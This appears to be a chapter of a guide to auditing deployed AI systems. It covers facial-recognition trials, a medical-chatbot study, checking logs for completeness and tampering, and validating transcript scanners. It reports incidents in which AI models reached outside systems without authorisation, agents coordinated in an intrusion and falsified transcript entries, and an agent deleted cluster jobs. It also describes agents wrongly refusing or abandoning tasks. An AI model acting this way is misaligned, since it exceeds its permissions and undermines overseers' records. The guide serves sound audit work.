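The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people walking past, and a computer compared their faces with a watchlist. When it found a likely match, it sent an alert to officers in a control room. They judged whether the match was credible and, if so, radioed a description to colleagues on the street. The officers were briefed never to treat an alert alone as proof of identity.

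Fussey watched the last six deployments from briefing to debriefing, mostly in the control room, while Murray led the legal analysis. They also read the force's documents and interviewed officers, regulators and campaigners. They counted 42 of the system's 46 alerts, leaving out three that came before the street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match.

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people, mostly in crowds, and checked the identity of 22. Eight of those 22 were the people on the watchlist and 14 were not.

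Eight of the system's 42 matches (19%) were confirmed correct, and Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the rest as 81% inaccuracy. But nobody checked the person's identity for 20 of those 34 matches, so between 8 and 28 of the 42 (19% to 67%) could have been correct. The top of that range is very unlikely, because some of the rejected matches were of the wrong sex.

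People also disagreed about how to count errors:

- The campaign group Big Brother Watch appears to have compared alerts with the matches that police confirmed on the street. By its count, 98% of police matches nationally were false.
- Other evaluators divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. This gives a tiny rate, because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour.
- Evaluators of a similar trial in South Wales counted an alert as false if the human operator rejected it. In London that would give 16 out of 42, or 38%, but it would also count as correct the 14 alerts that led officers to stop the wrong person.

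I think the most valuable evidence from London is about the officers, because their judgement was the safeguard. They accepted the first seven alerts in the count, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected an alert during the third deployment that Fussey watched, and from then on they rejected 16 of 35. An auditor who attended only the first two deployments, or only the later ones, would have missed this change.

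Handheld devices changed the process again at the final deployment, in Romford, where officers on the street received each alert at the same moment as the control room. The devices also displayed matches too weak to trigger an alert on the main system. The force had planned them partly as a second check on the control room's decisions, but street officers never overruled a decision to stop someone and often overruled a decision not to. They made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times and stopped the right person in two of those cases.

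In one of the other three cases, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room later judged the alert not credible. Fussey and Murray call the wider pattern a "presumption to intervene". An auditor would not have found it in the force's written plan, and would have missed most of it in a log that recorded only alerts and arrests.

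There was only one observer, so agreement between observers could not be measured. But Fussey and Murray compared their counts with those of the force's technical team, returned to officers with questions between deployments, and reviewed video of some disputed stops. The force chose not to reply to a draft of the report, but Thompson writes that it attacked the findings after publication.

These trials have ended, and the force now uses the technology far more. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people in that period, eight of them black, and that police arrested none of the ten. Euronews' *London police to scale up use of drones and live facial recognition*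 (2026) reported in June that the force planned to expand its use of the technology.

If the new figures are right, the system has improved greatly. The earlier observations still suggest two questions an auditor should ask about the new figures. The first is how many of the arrests came from an alert. At the first Romford deployment, police arrested eight people, but only two of the arrests resulted from a camera alert. Two of the others ran down a side street after passing the information boards, and officers chased and searched them, then arrested them for drug offences.

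The other question is who decides that an alert is false. Police did not stop four of the ten people, so someone apparently ruled those matches out without an identity check. In a Metropolitan Police pilot in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, fixed cameras replaced the ones on vans. What Fussey saw in a van in 2019 may not apply there, so an auditor would also need to watch the new set-up.

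### The public and medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a controlled study with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each case, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

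The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the cases to the models with no human user.

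| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole case | Mentioned one while talking to a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

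The table shows that relevant conditions came up less often in conversation than when the models had the full case, and that users then left many of them out of their answers. To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked information the model needed, and the user added further symptoms later in only seven of those.

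The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, using language models to play the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. They also did poorly on different cases than people did, which is a bigger problem for using them in an audit.

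The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine having an illness. Someone with a real headache may be more frightened but also knows more about the pain than a written case can convey, so I wouldn't assume that patients do worse. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. An auditor therefore shouldn't use 34.5% as a rate for a current product, but she can reuse the study's design by giving the same cases to the current model alone and to people using it.

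### Being watched

People may behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. At the housing office, a caseworker will probably open more files than usual when an auditor is sitting beside him, so seeing him open every file is weak evidence that he always does. If he approves a draft without opening the file while she is watching, that is much stronger evidence that he does the same when alone, since he is unlikely to be more careful then.

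The same reasoning supports part of what Fussey saw in London. The officers knew that an academic was in the control room, and they still accepted wrong matches and sent colleagues out before they had finished deciding. But officers who wanted the trial to look productive might also have stopped more people because he was there, and his observations can't rule that out.

The auditor can reduce the effect by staying long enough for people to get used to her and giving less weight to the first day. She can also compare the visits with the logs. Suppose caseworkers spent a median of 90 seconds on each draft while she watched, but 20 seconds in the weeks before they knew she was coming. Unless the drafts were unusually difficult that week, she has mostly seen the office on its best behaviour. Similar times would be reassuring about speed, though they wouldn't show that people read as carefully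 when alone. Secret observation would avoid the problem, but it deceives the staff and may be illegal. (AI models can also notice that someone is testing them, which calls for different methods.)

Even if people don't change their behaviour when watched, observation covers only the times when the auditor is there. The six deployments Fussey observed took place between June 2018 and February 2019, and officers' practice changed within those eight months.

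### Whether a few visits are just anecdotes

How much an auditor can conclude from one observation depends on the claim she is testing. The housing office says that caseworkers review *every* draft, so a single approval without a review makes the claim false, however many good reviews she saw before it. The operator may object that she watched one tired caseworker on one bad morning, but that doesn't matter when the claim is about every draft. To be sure of the case, she needs to have seen the whole event, confirmed with the logs that the caseworker hadn't opened the file earlier, and checked that the decision falls within the period that the claim covers.

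The office could then weaken its claim to "caseworkers review nearly every draft". The objection is valid against that claim, because a few visits can't establish a rate. Suppose caseworkers skip the review for 5% of drafts and the auditor watches 20 drafts. Even if the skipped reviews are independent of each other and nobody acts differently because she is watching, she has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none of them. If she sees one, she still can't report a rate of 5%, because she chose busy shifts on purpose and several of the 20 drafts may have come from the same caseworker.

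She may also have learned more about causes than the word "anecdote" suggests. Observers in the Thai clinics found that poor light and a strict quality threshold together led to rejected images. An auditor therefore has good reason to check the lighting in any other clinic that uses a similar system, even though the share of rejected images may be quite different there.

At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University recommended alternating between field observation and larger quantitative studies. At the housing office, after observing the approval at 10:47, the auditor would use the logs to count how many other drafts caseworkers approved within seconds, without anyone having opened the file.

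## Obtaining logs and checking that they are complete and genuine

The auditor of the housing office has watched a caseworker approve a draft in six seconds with the file closed, and she wants to know how often this happens. She can learn this from the logs only if the software recorded each time someone opened a file, the office still has those records, and the copy she receives is complete.

### What a usable log contains

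*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task and its constraints, the available tools, the stopping rules and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is the loop in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a database search, and reads the result or error message, until it finishes or reaches a limit. Outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade, along with what the grader saw and the rubric it used.

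Kirgis and colleagues were writing about tests of agents, and one of their examples shows why an evaluator needs all three parts. They examined logs from 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy in the agent's own instructions. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. An evaluator with only the final scores would have blamed the agents for the low scores. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average score for succeeding on all five of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

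A deployed system needs a fuller log, because its settings change over time and people act on its outputs.

| Part of the log | At the housing office | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application and payslips as the assistant received them; its instructions | Whether a wrong amount came from the assistant or from a missing page |
| Execution | Each look-up, calculation, error message and retry, with times | Where the draft went wrong |
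| Outputs | The proposed amount or refusal; the full draft letter | What the caseworker had in front of him |
| Version and settings | The model version, filters and approval rules in force at that moment | Which system produced the draft |
| Human action | Who opened the file and when; every edit; the approval; the letter as issued | Whether anyone reviewed the draft, and which errors caseworkers caught |

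Every entry also needs a shared case number so that the auditor can match an approval to its draft. The drafts may be stored on the model supplier's servers and the caseworkers' clicks in the office's own software. Some software saves the edited letter over the draft, which erases the evidence that the caseworker corrected anything.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes logging duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer,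 the Act's name for the operator. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A police force could record all of this and still leave out whether its officers accepted or rejected the match. The Act has no such list for benefits systems, so a benefits office could probably comply with a log that doesn't show whether anyone opened the file.

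None of these duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for the remaining high-risk systems, those built into regulated products. The postponement also covers deployers, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gained more time for itself.

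A six-month retention period is short for an audit. The housing office's claims cover April to September. If the office deletes each record after exactly six months, the records from April and May will be gone when an auditor arrives on December 1. She should therefore ask the office in her first letter to stop deleting records, even before she knows which ones she needs.

The supplier may keep its copies for less time than the office does. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models, which would be an increase for customers who currently have zero retention. An office that relies on its supplier's logs could therefore lose them long before an audit starts.

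### Getting the records out

Ideally the auditor has read-only access and extracts the records herself. If the office won't allow that, she can sit beside the engineer who runs the query and keep a copy of the query. A harmless-looking condition such as "status = complete" would exclude every draft that crashed or a caseworker abandoned. She should also ask for the records in their original form, with an explanation of each field, because whoever prepared a tidy spreadsheet may have left things out.

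She can then check the export for completeness in four steps:

1. Define the population of records, meaning all the records that the conclusion has to cover. Here it is every decision the office issued from April 1 to September 30, whether the application came by website, phone or post. She writes this down before she sees what the office can supply.
2. Reconcile the count with a source that doesn't depend on the log. Suppose the log holds 41,200 issued decisions, but the contractor that prints the letters billed the office for 41,950. She needs to explain the other 750. She also matches individual case numbers, because 300 missing decisions and 300 duplicates would leave the total unchanged.
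3. Look for gaps in sequence. Case numbers may jump from 20,418 to 20,731, or a branch may have no entries on a working Tuesday. Some gaps are innocent, since software can skip a number when a transaction fails. An unbroken sequence proves little if the export program numbered the records afresh.
4. Enter a known transaction and find it in the log. With the office's agreement, she submits an application from an invented tenant, with a block on any letter or payment, and notes the time and what appears on the screen. She repeats this for each way of applying. She also includes awkward cases, such as an application that triggers a filter and one that she abandons halfway, because the software may log those differently.

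Suppose 50 of the 750 are reprints and the other 700 came from one branch during two weeks of network trouble, when staff used a backup version of the assistant that kept no log. Those 700 are only 1.7% of the letters, but the office claims that fewer than 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, which allows about 42 wrong decisions in the whole period. The 700 unlogged decisions alone could contain more than that, and staff made them under unusual pressure.

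If she can't match every letter to the log, she can draw letters at random and look for each one there. If the log were missing 2% of decisions, she would have about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding all of 150 randomly chosen letters. Finding all 150 is fairly good evidence that less than 2% of decisions are missing. To show with the same confidence that less than 0.1% are missing, she would need to find all of about 3,000 letters.

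The known transaction shows only that logging works on the day she tries it. For earlier dates, she can check the log against the notes from her visits, such as her note that a caseworker corrected an income at 10:42 before approving the draft. If the log contains the approval but not the edit, she can't use it to count the errors caseworkers correct.

### A search of 141,000 transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests to find out whether its Claude models had also reached real systems from test environments that should have been sealed off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's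 systems. Anthropic had started the review on July 23 and identified all three incidents the next day.

In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. An auditor should ask the same questions about any large count of runs, because the total doesn't show what was left out.

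In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026, whereas the July report had dated the earliest ones to April. Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

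The population of runs to review was also hard to define. Anthropic had set out to review the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had given models access that nobody knew about. A list of environments with known internet access would have missed the environments where the incidents happened. It is safer to define the population using facts the company already knows, for example by including every cybersecurity test since a given date.

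Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included every transcript from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and agents that other agents had started. In the first stage, a search for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

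Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, much like entering a known transaction, but it shows only that the scanner can recognise cases like those four. The scan also couldn't find incidents in transcripts that nobody had saved. Records of outgoing network connections would show internet access more directly, because they don't depend on what the transcripts contain. Anthropic says it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

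METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so it can check whether Anthropic identified that period correctly.

### Filters that left no record

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed another gap. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

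The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters' blocking and the logging of their flags, so potentially dangerous exchanges never reached a reviewer. An auditor who looked only at the list of flags would have found no sign of trouble on these platforms and could easily have taken that for good behaviour.

The company could check for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts, which the setting had not switched off. It had a model check every message people sent during the period. That model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to try to make the AI system misbehave. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

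Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its previous risk report, from February. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in that period from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

An auditor could look for such a gap by comparing flags per thousand exchanges across every route users have into a system. A platform with millions of exchanges and no flags needs an explanation. She could also use each route to send a harmless test message that should trigger the filter, then check that the filter blocks it and that a flag appears in the log.

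### METR's six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR examined the Hugging Face incident with incomplete records. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems, but they could request more, and OpenAI supplied additional sets several times.

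During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can help explain how an attack unfolded but can't show what share of the agents took part, because the search tends to leave out agents that didn't.

METR noted in a draft report that its data was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected the 1,196 with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board where agents communicated during the incident.

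METR then checked the new set against the message board. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing some of their agent's actions, which counting the transcripts would not have revealed, so METR estimated that it had only a bit over 90% of the activity.

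The full copy of the board's storage area held about 20 million entries, and METR worked directly with only the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual marker for messages. METR and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication.

METR lists several remaining gaps:

- Some of the agents' communication took place elsewhere and is not in the board's records.
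- An unknown share of the transcripts appear to end early.
- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.
- OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence of redaction. The published report is harder to check because OpenAI let METR quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the cases METR found were small.

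### Checking that the records are genuine

A log is weaker evidence if the person or program whose actions it records can change it. The best protection is independent recording, in which a separate system makes its own copy as events happen. At the housing office, a server between the office and the model supplier could copy every request and reply to storage that neither the assistant nor the office's staff can alter. The office has to set this up in advance, so it can't help with last April's records.

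For records that already exist, the auditor can at least detect any later changes to them. As soon as she receives the export, she calculates its hash, a short code that a program derives from the contents of a file. Changing even one character gives a different hash. If the hash still matches three months later, the file has not changed since she received it, though it may already have been wrong then.

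Some systems apply the same idea to every entry as they write it. The hash of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hashing procedure. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all these hashes, so an outsider should regularly store a copy of the latest one. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

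The auditor should also compare the log with records that other people hold. She can pick 50 cases at random, obtain the letters as the contractor printed them, and compare the amounts in the letters with those in the log and with the payments from the office's bank account. Two records are independent only if they have different origins. If the figures in the office's case files are copied from the log every night, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

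Outside records can also reveal activity that nobody logged. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes an employee whose AI use the company was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster. That agent started several others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

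### Protecting the people in the records

The housing office's logs contain tenants' incomes, illnesses and family troubles, and record what each caseworker did minute by minute. Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with controlled access for independent evaluators. An operator can protect people in three main ways, and each makes the auditor's work harder.

The office can remove identifying details before it hands over the logs. If it deletes names, addresses and case numbers, the auditor can't match drafts to letters or do most of the completeness checks. If it instead replaces each case number with a code that stays the same across all the records, she can follow a case from application to letter, although a rare illness in a small town may still identify the tenant. Removing names also prevents her from checking whether the assistant treats people with foreign-sounding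 names differently. If the office's redaction software deletes the figures on payslips by mistake, she may wrongly conclude that the assistant ignored the tenant's income.

Under a restricted-room arrangement, the auditor reads the full records on the operator's premises or computers and takes no copies away. She keeps the detail but loses time and some independence. She may have to use the operator's tools, the operator may be able to see what she searches for, and she can't go back to a record months later when someone disputes her finding. METR analysed its transcripts at OpenAI with one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI initially limited it to 40 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million at METR's request. An operator could greatly reduce how much an auditor reads by refusing such a request, even if it withheld no records.

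Aggregate-only analysis protects privacy best. The auditor writes a question, such as "How many drafts did caseworkers approve without anyone opening the file?", and the office runs the query and returns a count. She never sees an individual case, so she can't judge whether a decision was right or notice a problem she didn't think to ask about. Operators often withhold small counts, because these could identify someone. A branch with 4,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.1% would have about four errors, and if the office hides every count below ten, the auditor would not see that number.

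At the housing office, she could ask for counts covering all 41,950 letters and read a few hundred full cases in a restricted room. She should choose those cases herself, at random, from the print contractor's list, because that list can include decisions missing from the log.

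## Finding behaviour in large numbers of logs

The housing office's log holds 41,200 decisions. An auditor who spent two minutes on each would need almost 1,400 hours, so she will read a small share herself and use a scanner for the rest. A scanner is an automatic method that marks the transcripts showing a given behaviour. It can be a word search, but it is often a language model that applies a rubric, a set of written rules for deciding whether the behaviour is present. Both kinds make mistakes, so the auditor has to find out how many.

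Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out the work in this order:

1. Define the purpose.
2. Organise the logs.
3. Explore them.
4. Refine the question.
5. Build a scanner.
6. Validate it.
7. Use the results.

Their running example is a scanner for refusals. They had tested AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.

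### From a purpose to a precise question

Auditors first need to decide what a search is for, because its purpose determines which mistakes matter. Kirgis and colleagues say that the purpose sets the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding agent has ever deleted a database. Deletions are rare and a person can quickly check each flagged case, so false alarms do little harm and the scanner should miss as few deletions as possible. If she instead wants to estimate how often something happens, missed cases make her estimate too low and false alarms make it too high, so she needs to know the scanner's rates of both errors.

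Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two language models read transcripts of test runs to find those in which an agent could get the answer without doing the task. Counting a flag from either model found 75% of the real cases but also flagged 20% of the clean transcripts. A stricter rule that favoured agreement between the models flagged only 4% of the clean transcripts but found just 39% of the real cases. The looser rule is better for finding incidents, as long as somebody has time to read all the flagged transcripts.

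In the second step, Dubois and colleagues put 1,247 transcripts into a database and removed empty and incomplete runs. An auditor should keep these runs, since they may include the failures she is looking for.

Then they read some transcripts. Scores had been unexpectedly low, and in several low-scoring runs the agent had declined important steps as too dangerous or given up partway. To see how common this was, they searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, including some clear ones that contained none of these words, because models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations.

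Keywords work better when a model always refuses in the same words. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same apology, which it typically submitted as answers. Counting these runs as failed attempts would have understated the model's capability. Other models worked on a task for a while and then declared it impossible or started giving the user instructions. The Institute used a language model to find these cases by labelling individual messages, but didn't validate the labels, so its figures for this behaviour are rough.

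After reading some transcripts, the auditor can refine her question. Dubois and colleagues first asked whether the evaluation had worked and ended up asking whether refusals explained the failures. They listed the signs to look for, such as an explicit "I cannot" or a drift into unrelated activity. At the housing office, the auditor could replace "Does the assistant handle income properly?" with "Does the draft leave out income that is listed in the application and counts under the rules?"

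### Writing the rubric

Dubois and colleagues sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). They gave the scanner whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In a trial on a handful of transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the instructions to make its job clear.

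They recommend defining every category, giving examples of what does and doesn't count, and supplying any background that the transcript lacks. The scanner should explain its decision before giving a label and cite the relevant lines, which makes false claims easier to catch. A rubric for the housing office might read:

1. List every source of income in the application for the month under assessment.
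2. Cross out any income that the rent-support rules ignore.
3. Compare the remaining total with the income figure in the draft.
4. If the draft leaves out any of it, answer "yes" and cite both the document and the line of the draft.
5. If a document is unreadable, answer "unclear".

Without the second line, the scanner would flag drafts that correctly ignored exempt income. Mohl and colleagues had a similar problem with a scanner for broken tools, which flagged missing software packages in a test where installing them was part of the task.

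Scanners also have trouble when the evidence is spread over a long log. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, three people labelled each of 200 cases. Language models agreed well with the people on narrow checks, such as file reading, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking all of its actions. Splitting a long log into parts can help with the narrow checks, but the scanner can then miss a contradiction between the first part and the last.

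A rubric can also lack a category for the failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The model doing the checking had often described such defects. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or the order-confirmation step. But the rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the model scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks, not on the rubric scores. This was one company's system, and a program generated the conversations, favouring difficult ones, so other scanners may miss far less. An auditor who inherits an operator's scanner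 should still find out what happens to a flag after the model raises it.

### Choosing transcripts for people to check

To validate a scanner, people label some transcripts and the auditor compares their labels with the scanner's. Three measures matter most:

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the scanner flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of clean transcripts that it leaves alone.
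- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are real cases.

The simplest way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs is to draw transcripts at random and have people label them all. This works badly for rare behaviour. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed real cases. If 1.3% of drafts leave out income, an auditor would have to read about 7,700 random drafts to find that many.

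She can save time by oversampling, or reading more of the drafts that are likely to contain a real case. She might also oversample serious cases, such as applications from tenants facing eviction. Her sample will then no longer resemble the whole log, so she has to reweight it by counting each draft once for every draft it represents.

Suppose the scanner flags 300 of 10,000 drafts. An auditor reads half of the flagged drafts and finds 51 real cases. She also reads a tenth of the other 9,700 and finds three that the scanner missed. Each of the 51 stands for two drafts and each of the three stands for ten, so she estimates that the scanner caught 102 real cases and missed 30, a recall of 77%. Counting each case once would give 51 of 54, or 94%, which is too high because she read a much larger share of the flagged drafts. The three missed cases have a large effect on the estimate. If she had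 found four, it would have been 72%.

The correction can be even larger in practice. One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners looked for test questions that left the answer format unclear. In the sample that people checked, it had flagged 14 of the 20 real cases, or 70%. After reweighting, its estimated recall was 25%, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 51%.

### Validating the scanner against people

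Human reviewers should label transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric. Otherwise the auditor may only be measuring how well the rubric fits a few familiar cases. Kirgis and colleagues recommend such a held-out set, and Mohl and colleagues finished their scanners before testing them on one.

Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner put 99.0% of 400 validation transcripts into the same category as a human researcher did. Despite this agreement, the definition of indirect refusal that the scanner followed was too narrow. When the team reviewed the results, they found models abandoning tasks with the excuse that the puzzle was unsolvable, and they widened the definition to include this. They then checked the new version on the same 400 transcripts. A fresh set would have been a better test, because those transcripts had prompted the change.

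Labellers should not see the scanner's answers before giving their own. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see them for the final test set, which may have inflated their agreement with the scanner. A single labeller can also miss defects. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people separately labelled 80 conversations and disagreed on eight. Seven of those disagreements were real defects that one of the two had missed. The auditor therefore needs at least two labellers for anything that takes judgement.

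If a second language model replaces the second person, agreement between the models doesn't show that their labels are right. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that showing this requires comparing the labels with the truth, usually an expert's validated judgement. They also point out that an analyst makes many choices, including which model to use, how to word the rubric and whether to label single actions or whole runs. Each choice may be defensible, but an analyst who tries several combinations can end up with the result she hoped for. The auditor should fix these choices before she sees any rates, and keep the rubric, settings and scanner output so that others can check them.

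### Correcting the flagged rate

In the last step, an auditor looking for incidents reads the flagged transcripts and reports what she finds. If she wants a rate instead, she has to correct for the scanner's errors, because the flagged rate usually differs from the true rate.

Flags come from two sources: real cases that the scanner catches and clean transcripts that it flags by mistake. So

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

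Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

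Suppose validation gave the housing scanner a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. It flagged 300 of 10,000 drafts, or 3%. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.28%. That is about 128 drafts, less than half the number of flags. Rounded to whole drafts, the scanner's results are:

| | Income left out | Nothing left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
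| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 9,674 | 9,700 |

The scanner correctly passes 98% of clean drafts, but there are so many of them that about two thirds of its flags are false. If 20% of drafts left out income, the same scanner would flag 1,600 real cases and 160 clean drafts, and its precision would be 91% instead of 34%. An auditor therefore can't reuse a precision figure from transcripts in which the behaviour was much more common.

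The corrected rate is also very sensitive to small errors in specificity. A specificity of 0.98 could come from eight false flags among 400 clean drafts. With 12 false flags, it would be 0.97 and the corrected rate would be zero. With four, it would be 0.99 and the corrected rate would be 2.5%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that includes the uncertainty from validation. If the auditor validated the scanner on 400 clean drafts and 100 real cases, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 3%. With 4,000 clean drafts, it would run from roughly 0.6% to 2.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then labelling more of whichever type of case narrows the interval most, which here is clean drafts.

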